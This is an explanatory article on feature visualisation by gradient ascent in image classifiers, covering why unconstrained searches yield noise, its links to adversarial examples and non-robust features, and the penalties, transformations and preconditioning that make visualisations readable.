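# Feature visualisation by gradient ascent, and whether robust models give more interpretable images

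## Units, input gradients and adversarial examples

Feature visualisation, also called activation maximisation, is a method for finding out what a part of a trained neural network responds to. A program starts from an image of random noise and repeatedly changes its pixels to make the chosen part respond more strongly. The final image is the visualisation. Researchers use the method mostly on networks that process images, because people can look at the result. On an ordinary network, the plain search tends to end in noisy patterns that mean nothing to a viewer. The same search produces recognisable pictures on networks trained to resist small, deliberately harmful changes to their inputs, and some researchers have concluded that these robust networks are more interpretable.

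Inception V1, also called GoogLeNet, is a network that classifies photographs into the categories of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled images. In *Feature Visualization*, Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017) made optimised images for all of its channels, the groups of neurons that share one filter. The photographs that most excite unit 6 in a middle layer named mixed4a suggest that it detects baseballs, but its optimised image shows stripes and is captioned "Baseball—or stripes?" Visualisation is meant to help with such questions. Because baseballs have stitching, photographs of them cannot easily show whether the unit responds to the ball or to the pattern on it.

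### From pixels to class scores

An image enters the network as a grid of numbers, one for each pixel and colour. Each layer computes new numbers from those of the layer before. A convolutional layer does this by applying the same small filter at every position. The filter's output at one position is a neuron, and its outputs at all positions together form a channel. Unit 6 is a channel, and its response to a whole image is the sum or the average of its values at all positions. According to the textbook chapter *Learned Features*, early layers of such networks respond to edges and simple textures, and later layers respond to objects or parts of objects. Inception V1 has more than 5,000 channels in its convolutional layers.

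The last layer outputs a raw score for each class, called a logit. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by taking the exponential of each one and dividing it by the sum of all the exponentials, so that the results add up to one. A visualisation can use any of these quantities as its unit, from a single neuron to a class probability.

### Following the gradient

The function f(x) gives the chosen unit's response to the image x. The derivative of f with respect to a pixel is the rate at which the response changes as that pixel gets brighter. The derivatives for all pixels make up the input gradient, ∇f(x), which has the same shape as the image. It gives the direction in pixel space in which a small change raises the response fastest. Back-propagation, the algorithm that computes gradients during training, computes the whole input gradient in one backward pass through the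 network.

Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, explain the gradient by way of a linear model. If the score were simply a weighted sum of the pixels, the weights would show directly how much each pixel matters, and they would be the same for every image. A deep network is far from linear, but close to any given image a linear function approximates it, and the weights of that function are the input gradient at that image. The approximation fails further away. The search therefore has to move in small steps and compute the gradient afresh after each one:

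x ← x + η∇f(x)

Here η is the step size. For a small enough step, the response grows by roughly η times the squared length of the gradient. The network's weights stay fixed throughout. Training uses the same gradient method but changes the weights instead of the images. *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization* (Zhu and Cangelosi, 2025) applies the method to convolutional networks and to vision transformers, a newer design not built around convolutional filters, and takes 1,000 steps per image. Since f has many peaks, the search finds a local maximum, and a different starting image may lead to a different picture.

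What the picture shows depends on what f measures. The usual choices are these:

| Objective | What f(x) measures | What it is for |
|---|---|---|
| Neuron | One filter's output at one position | A single feature at a single place |
| Channel | One filter's output over all positions | A feature wherever it occurs |
| Whole layer | The squared outputs of all channels in a layer | Amplifying whatever the layer already responds to (DeepDream) |
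| Logit | The score of a class before softmax | A picture of a class |
| Probability | The score of a class after softmax | A picture of one class as against the others |

Maximising a class's logit usually produces better pictures of the class than maximising its probability. The standard explanation is that softmax depends only on the differences between logits. If three classes each have a logit of 2, each has a probability of one third. Raising the first logit to 5 lifts that class's probability to about 0.91, but lowering the other two to −1 instead has the same effect. A search that maximises the probability of "banana" can therefore succeed by removing evidence for the other classes, without adding anything that looks like a banana. Simonyan and colleagues tried maximising the probability and found the results less visually prominent.

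The size of the gradient may also matter. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2019), in *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization*, point out that the gradient of a softmax probability contains the probability itself as a factor. When the network gives the class a probability of 0.001, as it well might for an image of noise, the gradient shrinks a thousandfold and the image hardly changes. The logarithm of the probability does not have this factor, and they report good results with it. Olah and colleagues saw no gain from a similar reformulation, though they agree that probabilities become usable once a strong model of natural images constrains the search. Logits also have a drawback, since an image that maximises the logit for "hartebeest" is likely to raise the logit for "impala" as well. Such an image shows features of the class, but not necessarily the ones that distinguish it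 from other classes.

### Where the method came from

Neuroscientists had long studied brain cells by looking for the stimuli that make them fire. *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network* (Erhan, Bengio and colleagues, 2009) applied the idea to artificial networks and named it activation maximisation. Researchers could already inspect a first layer by displaying its weights as small images. For a unit in a higher layer, some had added up the images of the filters below it, weighted by the strength of its connections to them, but this ignores the nonlinear steps between layers. Erhan and colleagues started each search from random pixels and, after every step, rescaled the image to the average norm (Euclidean length) of the training examples. Without such a limit, a search can often raise the response just by increasing the contrast.

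They worked with 28 × 28 pixel images of handwritten digits and 12 × 12 pixel patches of natural images. To their surprise, most of the nine random starting points led to roughly the same pattern for a given unit, and that pattern mostly did not activate the other units in the layer. On 20 × 20 pixel patches, the search no longer settled on a single maximum. They suspected that the method had worked because the data were simple, and doubted that it would still give one simple picture per unit on larger images.

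Simonyan and colleagues nevertheless made that move in 2013, using a classifier they had trained on 1.2 million ImageNet photographs. Because the training was supervised, they knew which output belonged to which class and could maximise a chosen class's logit, minus a penalty on the image's norm. *Inceptionism* (Mordvintsev, Olah and Tyka, 2015) started from photographs instead of noise and amplified whatever a whole layer responded to. A cloud that looked slightly like a bird looked more like one with each pass, until a detailed bird appeared. Google released the code as DeepDream. According to Google's *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* (2018), it grew into a small art movement, while the research behind it moved on to individual neurons.

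### Optimised images and natural exemplars

A simpler way to find images that excite a unit is to run a large collection of photographs through the network and keep those with the highest responses. These natural exemplars are real pictures, and finding them requires no gradient. Nguyen and colleagues list the drawbacks: each unit needs a pass over the whole collection, the most informative image may not be in it, and a photograph contains many things at once. If a bird on a branch excites a unit, either the bird or the branch may be responsible.

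Optimisation can separate what causes a response from what accompanies it. The gradient changes pixels only in ways that raise the response, so any structure that emerges from the noise does so because it helped raise the response. If stripes without a ball strongly excite unit 6, the ball is not necessary. *Curve Detectors*, a study of one family of units in Inception V1, uses the same reasoning to treat the curves that optimisation produces as evidence that curves cause these units to respond.

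Sometimes a network has also learned what usually appears alongside an object. Mordvintsev and colleagues maximised the class "dumbbell" and got dumbbells with a muscular arm attached, perhaps because the training photographs seldom showed one without the other. Nguyen and colleagues give a more convincing example because they also tested the network on real photographs. They searched for images that would make a captioning network output "A bird is sitting on a branch" and got branches with no birds. When they then used an image editor to remove the bird from a photograph of a bird on a branch, the network's caption still mentioned a bird.

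Optimised images can also mislead. A search normally returns one extreme example, whereas a dataset shows the whole range of responses, from weak to strong. Olah and colleagues discuss a unit whose optimised image has eyes and downward curves that suggest the top of a dog's head. Further optimised images, forced to differ from one another, pointed to fur texture instead. The photographs were broadly consistent with this, including one of a spoon with a colour and texture close enough to fur. The causal argument also establishes only that a pattern is enough to excite the unit. Exemplars are the natural place to check whether that pattern is what excites it in ordinary photographs.

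### Adversarial examples and adversarial training

*Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013) appeared in the same month as Simonyan and colleagues' paper and used a very similar search for a different purpose. Dumitru Erhan, the first author of the 2009 report, was a co-author. The researchers started from a photograph that a network classified correctly, chose a wrong class, and looked for the smallest change to the pixels that would make the network choose that class. The altered pictures were hard to tell from the originals, yet AlexNet, a well-known classifier of the time, labelled every one shown in the paper as an ostrich. The researchers called such inputs adversarial examples. The term now covers any input that someone has changed in a way people barely notice, so that the network's output changes greatly.

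The direction of the change to an image matters far more than its size. On handwritten digits, Szegedy and colleagues reduced a classifier's accuracy to zero with perturbations of about 0.06 per pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1. Random noise about sixteen times larger made the digits hardly readable but left accuracy at 51%. Many of the altered images also fooled networks with a different design or different training data. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) stressed that linear classifiers share this weakness with deep networks.

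Adversarial attacks and feature visualisation both follow a gradient through a frozen network to change an image's pixels. An attack starts from a photograph and must stay close to it, while a visualisation usually starts from noise and has no such constraint.

The most direct defence is to train on such examples. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, stated this as a single problem. Let θ be the network's weights, L the loss (a measure of how wrong the output is), y the correct label of image x, and δ a perturbation. With perturbations limited to an L2 ball of radius ε, adversarial training looks for

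min over θ of E₍x,y₎ [ max over ‖δ‖₂ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

where E is the average over the training data. The inner part finds the worst perturbation of each image within the ball, and the outer part adjusts the weights to make even that worst case harmless. With ε at zero the formula reduces to ordinary training, which produces what researchers call a standard network.

The L2 ball limits the Euclidean length of the perturbation, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. A colour image of 224 × 224 pixels has 150,528 entries, so changing each of them by 0.01 gives a length of about 3.9. A perturbation of the same length can also change only a few pixels, by larger amounts. Mądry and colleagues wrote the formula for any set of allowed perturbations, but in their own experiments they used the L∞ ball, which limits the change to each entry separately.

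No one can solve the inner problem exactly for a deep network, so Mądry and colleagues approximated it with projected gradient descent. This method takes a step that raises the loss, moves the image back to the edge of the ball if the step took it outside, and repeats. They then updated the weights on the perturbed images. Each round of training therefore includes a short gradient search over pixels, much like the one used to make a visualisation. When they restarted the search from 100,000 random points, they found no perturbation with a clearly higher loss, which is encouraging but not a proof. The resulting robustness was partial, and their network for CIFAR10, a set of small colour photographs, classified 46% of images correctly under the strongest attacks they tried.

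### Three meanings of "more interpretable"

The claim that robust networks are more interpretable can mean at least three things. The weakest is that a person can tell what the networks' visualisations depict.

A visualisation may also be predictive, meaning that it helps people judge how the unit will respond to new images. *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2020) measured this by showing people visualisations of a unit and asking which of two photographs would strongly activate it. A visualisation can be predictive without being recognisable, since a texture that people can't name may be enough for them to pick the right photograph.

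The most demanding meaning is that the image is faithful, meaning that it reflects how the network processes ordinary inputs. A faithful image of a cat unit should activate many of the same intermediate units as photographs of cats do. People who apply the method do not always claim this much. *Class Visualizations and Activation Atlases for Enhancing Interpretability* (2026), which visualises tissue and cancer classes in pathology, warns readers not to take its images for "faithful reconstructions of internal decision mechanisms".

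Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), in *Don't trust your eyes*, built a unit whose visualisation is interpretable in some of these senses but not others. They added a small circuit to a trained classifier. The circuit detects whether the input is a photograph or an image under optimisation, and passes on a different signal in each case. On photographs, the unit responds to feathers and not to donuts, but visualising it produces a donut. The picture is recognisable, but anyone who used it to predict whether the unit responds to a photograph of a donut or one of a feather would choose wrongly, and the signal that produced it plays no part in the unit's response to photographs. Because they altered the network to get this result, it does not establish how often anything similar happens in unaltered networks.

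## Why unconstrained optimisation produces patterns people cannot read

Gradient ascent on a standard network nearly always raises the unit's response, but people can seldom recognise anything in the resulting image. In their 2019 survey, Nguyen and colleagues started from a random image and maximised the "bell pepper" output of CaffeNet, a version of AlexNet. The network classified the final image as a bell pepper, but people see only fine noise in unnatural colours. Such noise has a high spatial frequency, meaning its values change sharply from one pixel to the next.

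*Feature Visualization* (Olah et al.) reports that carefully tuning the step size does not remove the noise. If the optimisation runs long enough, the image usually also shows some of what the neuron detects, but noise still dominates.

A search can also end with an image that has hardly changed. In *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) started from photographs or noise and maximised single neurons in the second-to-last layer of ResNet-50, a common convolutional network. On the standard network, the results often resembled the starting image, and the rest tended to show abstract patterns. They also changed the pixels of one photograph until that layer responded almost exactly as it did to an unrelated photograph. The altered photograph still looked much as it had before, so a standard network's internal response can change greatly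 without any change to the image that a person would notice.

### How the noise relates to adversarial examples

Olah and colleagues call the result of an unconstrained search an adversarial example. Nguyen and colleagues use that term only when the search starts from a real image, and call the result a rubbish or fooling example when it starts from a random one. Attacks and visualisations also have different goals. An attack can stop as soon as the network gives the wrong label, while a visualisation with no limit on the size of the change continues towards the highest response it can reach. If the unit is a neuron in a middle layer, none of its responses counts as a mistake.

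A network can give confident answers to noise even without optimisation. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy gave 10,000 images of random noise to a network trained on handwritten digits. The network assigned some digit a probability above one half for 98% of them, and its average confidence in those cases was 93%. They then added a single gradient step towards a chosen class to CIFAR10-sized noise images. This produced the chosen label in 75% of attempts, averaged over the ten classes.

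### The fooling images of 2014

Before their 2019 survey, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune had met the problem in *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled* (2014). They tested AlexNet and LeNet, a small network for handwritten digits. Most of their experiments used an evolutionary algorithm, which made random changes to a collection of images and kept the image with the highest probability for each class. One version changed the pixels separately, and another changed a small formula for drawing the image, which favoured symmetry and repetition. They also ran gradient ascent on AlexNet's class probabilities, which could reach 99.99% with mostly unrecognisable images.

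| Network | Images | Median confidence |
|---|---|---|
| LeNet | Evolved pixel by pixel, 200 generations | 99.99% |
| LeNet | Evolved regular patterns, 200 generations | 99.99% |
| AlexNet | Evolved pixel by pixel, 20,000 generations | 21.59% |
| AlexNet | Evolved regular patterns, 5,000 generations | 88.11% |
| AlexNet | Real photographs, all | 60.3% |
| AlexNet | Real photographs, correctly classified | 86.7% |

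These figures describe networks more than a decade old. They were startling at the time because AlexNet was about as confident in the regular patterns as in photographs it classified correctly. The researchers had hoped the evolved images would be recognisable.

Adding the fooling images to the training data as an extra class did not help LeNet. After repeated rounds of retraining, an evolutionary algorithm still found new images with a median confidence of 99.15%. For AlexNet, median confidence fell from 88.1% to 11.7%. But the retrained AlexNet also put 45 of 70 quite different formula-drawn images, which people can recognise, into the extra class. It had apparently learned to detect the style of drawing, which is easy to tell from a photograph.

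Nguyen and colleagues explain the results by how a classifier learns to divide pixel space between the classes. The region it gives to each class can be far larger than the part that contains real examples, so an image deep inside the region for "starfish" may get a high probability although it lies far from any photograph of a starfish. The search needs to produce only features that separate the class from others, such as the red stitching on a white background in the image for "baseball". Goodfellow and colleagues doubted that this structure matters. Because noise can also get a high probability, they attributed the regular shapes to the method used to draw the images.

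If this explanation is right, a model that also learns how likely an image is to occur could discount such inputs. In 2014 no such model could handle ImageNet, but Goodfellow and colleagues tested one on handwritten digits, and it still misclassified 97.5% of adversarial examples. Learning the distribution of images is therefore not enough to prevent adversarial errors.

### A linear example

A simple calculation shows how a search can raise a score without producing a visible picture. Suppose that a unit's score is

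f = v + 0.05 (u₁ + u₂ + … + u₁₀,₀₀₀)

Here v is the amount of a pattern that people can see, such as the outline of a pepper. Each u is the amount of a pattern too fine or faint to notice. The directions of these patterns are all at right angles to one another. The visible pattern has a coefficient of 1, twenty times as large as any of the others.

These coefficients make up the gradient. Its squared length is 1² + 10,000 × 0.05² = 1 + 25 = 26, so the visible direction accounts for 1/26 of it, or about 4%. A step of length 1 along the gradient raises the score by the gradient's length, √26, or about 5.1. The visible pattern changes by about 0.2, which adds about 0.2 to the score. Each of the 10,000 invisible patterns changes by about 0.01, and together they add the other 4.9.

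A step of length 1 along the visible direction alone would raise the score by 1. A step of 0.2 along the gradient gives the same rise but changes the visible pattern by less than 0.04. That would explain why a search that starts from a photograph can end with what looks like the same photograph. A search that starts from noise and goes much further does add some of the visible pattern, but it always adds about five times as much of the invisible ones, measured by length.

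A random step of length 1 in the same space typically changes the score by only about 0.05, up or down, because the small contributions mostly cancel. The gradient step changes it a hundred times as much because it gives every contribution the same sign.

### Many small effects in high dimensions

Goodfellow and colleagues proposed that adversarial examples arise mainly because many small changes to an image add up to a large change in a linear score. If an image has n pixel values, the weights have an average size of m, and each value may change by at most ε, then the best perturbation raises the score by εmn. This increase grows with n even though no single change gets larger. With 150,528 values, an average weight size of 0.01 and ε = 0.007, the increase is about 10.5.

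Deep networks are not linear, but many of their parts are nearly linear because designers choose such parts to make training easier. "Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples" tested the effect of this near-linearity by moving every pixel value by the same small amount, in the direction given by the gradient's sign. On GoogLeNet, a change of 0.007, about the smallest difference an ordinary image file can store, was enough to alter the classification of a photograph. Moving a digit image further along such a direction changed the class scores in nearly straight lines. The paper also tested radial basis function networks, whose units respond only near a learned point. These networks made no confident errors on random noise, but they generalise too poorly to be a practical remedy.

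Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, object that the argument covers only the perturbation's effect, which grows with the number of pixels. The ordinary score grows in proportion, so the ratio between them stays the same. They trained linear classifiers to tell handwritten 3s from 7s, first at 28 × 28 pixels and then with the same digits enlarged to 200 × 200. The larger images had more than 50 times as many pixels, but the change per pixel needed to fool the classifier on 99% of the digits stayed about the same, and it looked equally strong to the eye.

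They also constructed a case with no adversarial examples. The left half of each 100 × 100 pixel image was random noise, and the right half was black in one class and white in the other. A linear classifier learned to ignore the noise. Following its gradient from a black image turned the right half grey and then white, as a person would expect.

The objection weakens the claim that high dimension alone is enough. The arithmetic of the linear example still holds, but it assumes that the unit gives some weight to thousands of invisible directions, and the classifier in the black-and-white task gave them none. We still have to explain why trained networks do give them weight.

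Tanay and Griffin base their explanation on the data manifold, the small, curved part of pixel space in which natural images lie. A classifier's boundary must separate the classes within the manifold, but outside it the boundary can tilt at almost any angle. If images hardly vary in some direction, a large weight on that direction has little effect on accuracy, yet a small step along it can cross the boundary. In their experiments with linear classifiers, stronger penalties on the weights removed the most severe cases, which they regard as a symptom of overfitting. It is less clear whether this applies to deep networks. They note that the weights of their digit classifiers look roughly like an average 3 minus an average 7, while the perturbations that fool GoogLeNet look like noise.

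### Checkerboard patterns in the gradient

Part of the noise comes from the way networks shrink images. Many convolutional layers have a stride of 2, so the filter moves two pixels at a time and the output has half the width and height of the input. Back-propagation computes a pixel's gradient by adding up the pixel's influence through every filter position that covers it. *Deconvolution and Checkerboard Artifacts* (Odena, Dumoulin and Olah, 2016) shows that this can treat neighbouring pixels unequally. With a filter three pixels wide and a stride of 2, every other pixel in a row is covered by two filter positions and the pixels between are covered by one. In two dimensions these counts multiply, so some pixels are covered by four positions and others by one, which produces a checkerboard pattern whatever the image contains.

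The extreme case is a single-pixel filter with a stride of 2, which skips three quarters of its input pixels, so only the remaining quarter receives any gradient. *Model Stitching and Visualization How GAN Generators can Invert Networks in Real-Time* (2023) points out that ResNet-34 and ResNet-50 both contain such filters.

The gradient can be uneven even when a filter covers every pixel equally often. *Smooth Deep Saliency* (2024) gives an example with a 16 × 16 image and a 2 × 2 filter that moves two pixels at a time, so it covers each pixel exactly once. Three of the filter's weights are 1 and the fourth is −1, and the gradient of the summed output repeats these weights in every 2 × 2 block of the image.

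Max-pooling, another way of shrinking an image, keeps only the largest value in each small window. When the gradient is passed backwards, all of it goes to the position that held that value. Odena and colleagues suspected that this causes a less regular kind of noise. In *Saliency Strikes Back*, Muzellec, Fel and colleagues (2023) later measured how much of the gradient's strength lay in high frequencies as it passed backwards through a ResNet50. The share jumped at each max-pooling step. An untrained ResNet50 behaved similarly, and replacing max-pooling with averaging clearly reduced the effect.

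The untrained network is the strongest evidence, since it has learned nothing and its noise must come from its design. Odena and colleagues also found severe artefacts in DeepDream images made with the network in a fixed position relative to the image. Shifting the network at every step reduced them, which makes sense if the pattern comes from the network's grid and not from the picture.

Muzellec and colleagues go further and treat the high frequencies as uninformative. In their tests, the filtered gradient predicted the effect of small changes to the image almost as well as the full gradient. But a prediction that holds for most small changes can still fail for the one that optimisation produces. In the linear example, leaving out all the invisible directions alters the predicted effect of a random step by about 0.05, and that of a step along the gradient by 4.9.

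Strides and pooling do not account for all the noise. Filtering made less difference for a vision transformer than for convolutional networks, and Muzellec and colleagues suspect another cause there. Odena and colleagues wondered whether the uneven gradient also makes adversarial examples worse, because small changes to a few pixels with large gradients could have outsized effects, but they did not test this.

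### What "steepest" means

The direction of steepest ascent depends on how distance is measured. Gradient ascent usually uses Euclidean distance between pixel values, which treats a faint outline and a faint layer of static as equally large changes if their squared pixel differences have the same sum. People do not see them as equal. Natural images also vary mostly in broad shapes and little in fine grain, because neighbouring pixels tend to be alike.

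In the linear example, the choice of distance measure matters a good deal, even though the unit and its score stay the same. If the limit applies to the largest change in any one direction, the best step changes all 10,001 directions by the same amount, and the visible one contributes 1/501 of the rise, or about 0.2%. Suppose instead that images vary ten times less along each invisible direction than along the visible one, and that the distance measure therefore counts a change in an invisible direction as ten times longer. The steepest step then divides each coefficient by the square of the factor applied to its direction, so it changes each invisible direction by 0.0005 for every 1 in the visible direction. The visible pattern now makes up 99.75% of the step's squared length in ordinary pixel distance and contributes 80% of the rise.

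Olah and colleagues found that, on GoogLeNet, limiting the largest change per pixel increased the high frequencies, while measuring the size of a change in a way that adjusts for the correlations in natural images reduced them. The choice of measure does not move the peaks of the unit's response, but it can change which peak the search reaches. They could not tell whether the adjusted search would end in a different place or would reach the same place sooner, because the ordinary search was still improving when they stopped it.

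In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) trace adversarial vulnerability to a mismatch between two distances. They analyse a simple task with two classes, each a Gaussian cloud of points, with opposite means. When the directions vary independently, the most accurate classifier weights each one by its mean divided by its variance. It can therefore give noticeable weight to a direction in which the classes barely differ, if images vary little along it. They prove that, for a given total variance, the classifier is least vulnerable when the data vary equally in all directions.

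The coefficients of the linear example can arise this way. If the visible direction has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1, its weight is 1. If each invisible direction has a mean of 0.0005 and a standard deviation of 0.1, its weight is 0.0005 / 0.1² = 0.05.

### Predictive but fragile features

In that version of the example, the invisible directions are also useful. A classifier that used only the visible direction would be right about 84% of the time, and one that used only the sum of the 10,000 invisible directions would be right about 69% of the time. Using all of them raises accuracy to about 87%, so training for accuracy alone favours a network that uses the invisible directions too. But a perturbation of length 0.1, spread evenly over the invisible directions, is enough to make the average of their sum point to the wrong class. A perturbation of the same length along the visible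 direction lowers its average only from 1 to 0.9.

Ilyas and colleagues call these non-robust features and argue that real datasets contain many of them. They define a feature as any function g that maps an image x to a number. With two classes, labelled y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if the average of y·g(x) is positive. It is robustly useful if the average stays positive when an adversary adds a perturbation δ to each image, within the allowed limit, to make y·g(x + δ) as small as possible. A non-robust feature is useful but not robustly useful. On this account, an adversarial perturbation works by changing features that do help the network classify images correctly.

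The main experiment in "Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features" starts from a labelled dataset and a standard classifier. For each training image, the researchers chose a new class, perturbed the image slightly until the classifier assigned it to that class, and replaced the old label with the new one. A picture that still looks like a dog to a person might now be labelled "cat". The researchers then trained a new network from scratch on these apparently mislabelled pictures and tested it on ordinary images with correct labels.

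In one dataset, they chose the new classes at random, so an image's visible content was almost no help in predicting its new label. In the other, they gave every image from the same old class the same new class, for example labelling all dogs as cats. The visible content then did predict the new label, but a network that learned from it would be wrong on the test set, where it would call every dog a cat.

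| Training data | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy on Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Perturbed images, random new labels | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Perturbed images, new label fixed by the old class | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Restricted ImageNet is a version of ImageNet with fewer, broader classes. On CIFAR-10, random guessing would give 10% accuracy. The new networks must have learned patterns from the perturbations that also occur in unaltered images, because nothing else in the training data linked a picture to its correct class.

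The dataset with random labels has a possible flaw. A perturbation aimed at "cat" may add a trace of visible cat features, and *Robust Feature Leakage*, Gabriel Goh's comment on the experiment, showed that a network can learn a little from such traces. The dataset with fixed labels avoids this problem because its visible features are strongly associated with the wrong class. Its CIFAR-10 result of 43.7% is therefore the more important of the two, even though it is lower.

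A companion experiment gives weaker support. Ilyas and colleagues also built a dataset meant to contain only the features a robust network uses, and ordinary training on it produced a network with some robustness. When Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) repeated this in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, the network classified only 2.0% of images correctly under a fairly strong attack, compared with 61.6% for an adversarially trained one. They found that the supposedly robust images still contained non-robust features. They did reproduce the results with relabelled images.

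Some adversarial examples have sources other than non-robust features, as Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge. In *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, Nakkiran (2019) constructed perturbations that fool one network but do not transfer to others trained in the same way. A new network trained on the perturbed images, labelled with the classes the fooled network assigns them, does not learn to classify ordinary images. The perturbations seem to exploit accidental details of the first network's weights.

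Crawford and colleagues tried to measure how common such accidents are. For each attacked network, they trained four more that differed only in their random starting weights. They took a perturbation to involve features of the data if it also changed the output of those four, and counted it as a bug if it didn't. On CIFAR-10, many of the successful attacks with very small perturbations were bugs, but beyond a certain size, most attacks changed features of the data. When the researchers slightly shifted, rotated or recoloured the images, ordinary adversarial examples kept their false label 95% of the time, while 86% of examples built not to transfer to other networks went back to the correct label.

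It is also uncertain what the fragile features are. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) hypothesises that many of them are small, highly predictive parts of things people do see, such as a dog's nose or a cat's whiskers. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) questions how real they are, arguing that if they were as useful as ordinary visual features, a network should be able to learn good representations from them alone, even without training on class labels. Some researchers have also linked adversarial vulnerability to superposition, in which a layer stores more features than it has neurons by representing them as overlapping directions.

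### Errors of the search or facts about the unit

Olah and colleagues describe the noise as a kind of cheating, because it excites neurons in ways "that don't occur in real life". Training adjusts a unit's response to photographs but leaves its response to static largely to chance. Checkerboards also appear in untrained networks, so some of the noise is unrelated to what a unit has learned. On this view, the search has reached images for which the unit's response means little, and removing the noise loses nothing of interest.

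Ilyas and colleagues disagree, arguing that if networks use imperceptible features to classify ordinary photographs, those features are part of what the units detect. A constraint that makes a visualisation readable hides these features and makes the unit look simpler than it is. They conclude that no explanation of such a network can be both faithful and meaningful to people, and that the problem has to be fixed in training.

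In one sense the noise is never an error, because the gradient is a correct derivative and the unit does respond to the final image as strongly as recorded during the search. A checkerboard also reflects a real property of the network, which is more sensitive to some pixels than to their neighbours, but it is not a property of the objects in photographs, such as peppers. To understand how a unit treats photographs, one needs to know how much of the noise comes from features that photographs also contain.

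The relabelling experiment suggests that some of it does, but the experiment used small perturbations of photographs, aimed at class labels, so it does not establish what a long search from noise produces for a neuron in a middle layer. The evidence from fooling images is mixed. When Nguyen and colleagues evolved regular patterns on one AlexNet and tested them on another that differed only in its starting weights, the two networks agreed on the label for 64% of the images. Only 6% got a confidence of at least 99% from both. Between AlexNet and GoogLeNet, agreement on the label fell to about a fifth. Many of these patterns therefore depend on something that different networks learn, but much of the extreme confidence is specific to one network.

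## Constraints that make the images readable

Researchers rarely publish the results of a plain search. They usually constrain it, most simply by subtracting a penalty from the unit's response:

x* = the image x that maximises f(x) − λR(x)

Here f(x) is the unit's response, as before. The regulariser R(x) grows as the image becomes less natural by some chosen measure, and λ sets its weight. Each step now moves up the gradient of f and down the gradient of R. When λ is zero, this is the plain search. If λ is very large, the image mostly just minimises R and shows almost nothing about the unit. No known formula separates natural images from all others, so every R is a rough substitute.

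*Feature Visualization* places the constraints on a scale from weak to strong. At the weak end the search may produce any image, and at the strong end it can only choose among existing photographs (natural exemplars). Random transformations, learned models of images and penalties on fine detail lie in between. Stronger constraints give more realistic pictures, but they also make it harder again to tell what causes the activation from what merely appears alongside it.

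In their 2019 survey, Nguyen and colleagues interpret these constraints in terms of probability. Maximising f(x) − λR(x) gives the same image as maximising exp(f(x)) × exp(−λR(x)). The second factor works as a prior, an assumption about how likely each image is before considering the unit. A penalty on the squared norm, for example, amounts to a Gaussian prior centred on the average training image. Searching without a penalty assumes that all images, including static, are equally likely.

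### Penalties on fine detail

Total variation adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels. Take a row of eight pixels, with values from 0 for black to 1 for white. If faint static makes them alternate between 0.4 and 0.6, the seven differences of 0.2 add up to 1.4. A sharp edge, four black pixels followed by four white ones, adds up to only 1. Penalising total variation therefore discourages static most, but it also discourages edges.

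Slightly blurring the image at every step has a similar effect. The update becomes

x ← r(x) + η∇f(x)

where r is the blur. It can be any operation that makes the image more regular, even one that has no gradient. To see how blurring relates to a penalty, think of the image as a sum of waves of different frequencies. A blur shrinks each wave by a fixed proportion, and shrinks the high frequencies most. A gradient step on a squared penalty also shrinks a number by a fixed proportion, so blurring is equivalent to a squared penalty that weighs high frequencies more heavily. It too weakens real edges. A bilateral filter, which averages a pixel mainly with neighbours of similar colour, preserves them better.

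These methods improve the local texture of an image but not its overall layout. The survey describes images for "bell pepper" with several scattered pieces of pepper instead of one whole pepper. Adding another patch of shiny green skin raises the response, and a penalty on differences between neighbouring pixels does not prevent this repetition. Researchers have had some success with favouring changes near the centre of the image or starting from an average of real photographs.

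### Random transformations

The program can also shift, rotate or rescale the image at random before each step, so that the search maximises the average response over many slightly different versions of the image. If a checkerboard with squares one pixel wide moves by one pixel, its light and dark squares swap, so a pattern that raised the response in one position may lower it in the next, while the same shift hardly changes the outline of a pepper. Olah and colleagues found that even small transformations help a great deal, especially together with a penalty on high frequencies.

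These older techniques are still in use. *SALVE* (2025) combines total variation, a norm penalty and random transformations to visualise the features of a sparse autoencoder, a model trained to represent a layer's activity using a few features from a large learned dictionary. *Deep Dreams Are Made of This* (2026) visualises parts of a diffusion model, a network that generates images by removing noise. The paper applies the transformations and the total variation penalty to the compressed grid of numbers that a decoder turns into the picture. This method needs two further penalties to keep the search from pushing the grid to values outside the decoder's normal range.

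### Searching in a different basis

A different measure of distance, as in the previous section, can also hold back high frequencies without any penalty. To use one, the program stores the image as a list of other numbers, z, and computes the pixels as x = Mz, where M is a fixed matrix that can be inverted. The gradient with respect to z is Mᵀ∇f(x), so a step in z changes the image by

ηMMᵀ∇f(x)

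instead of η∇f(x). The path changes, but the unit's response to each image does not. The peaks also stay where they were, because the gradient in z is zero only where the gradient in x is zero. This technique is called preconditioning.

Olah and colleagues chose coordinates that are uncorrelated in natural images and vary by equal amounts. The Fourier transform, which splits an image into waves, gives uncorrelated coordinates if the correlation between neighbouring pixels is the same everywhere in the image. The program then multiplies each coordinate by the typical strength of its frequency in natural images. This strength appears twice in the formula above, which produces the squared factor from the linear example.

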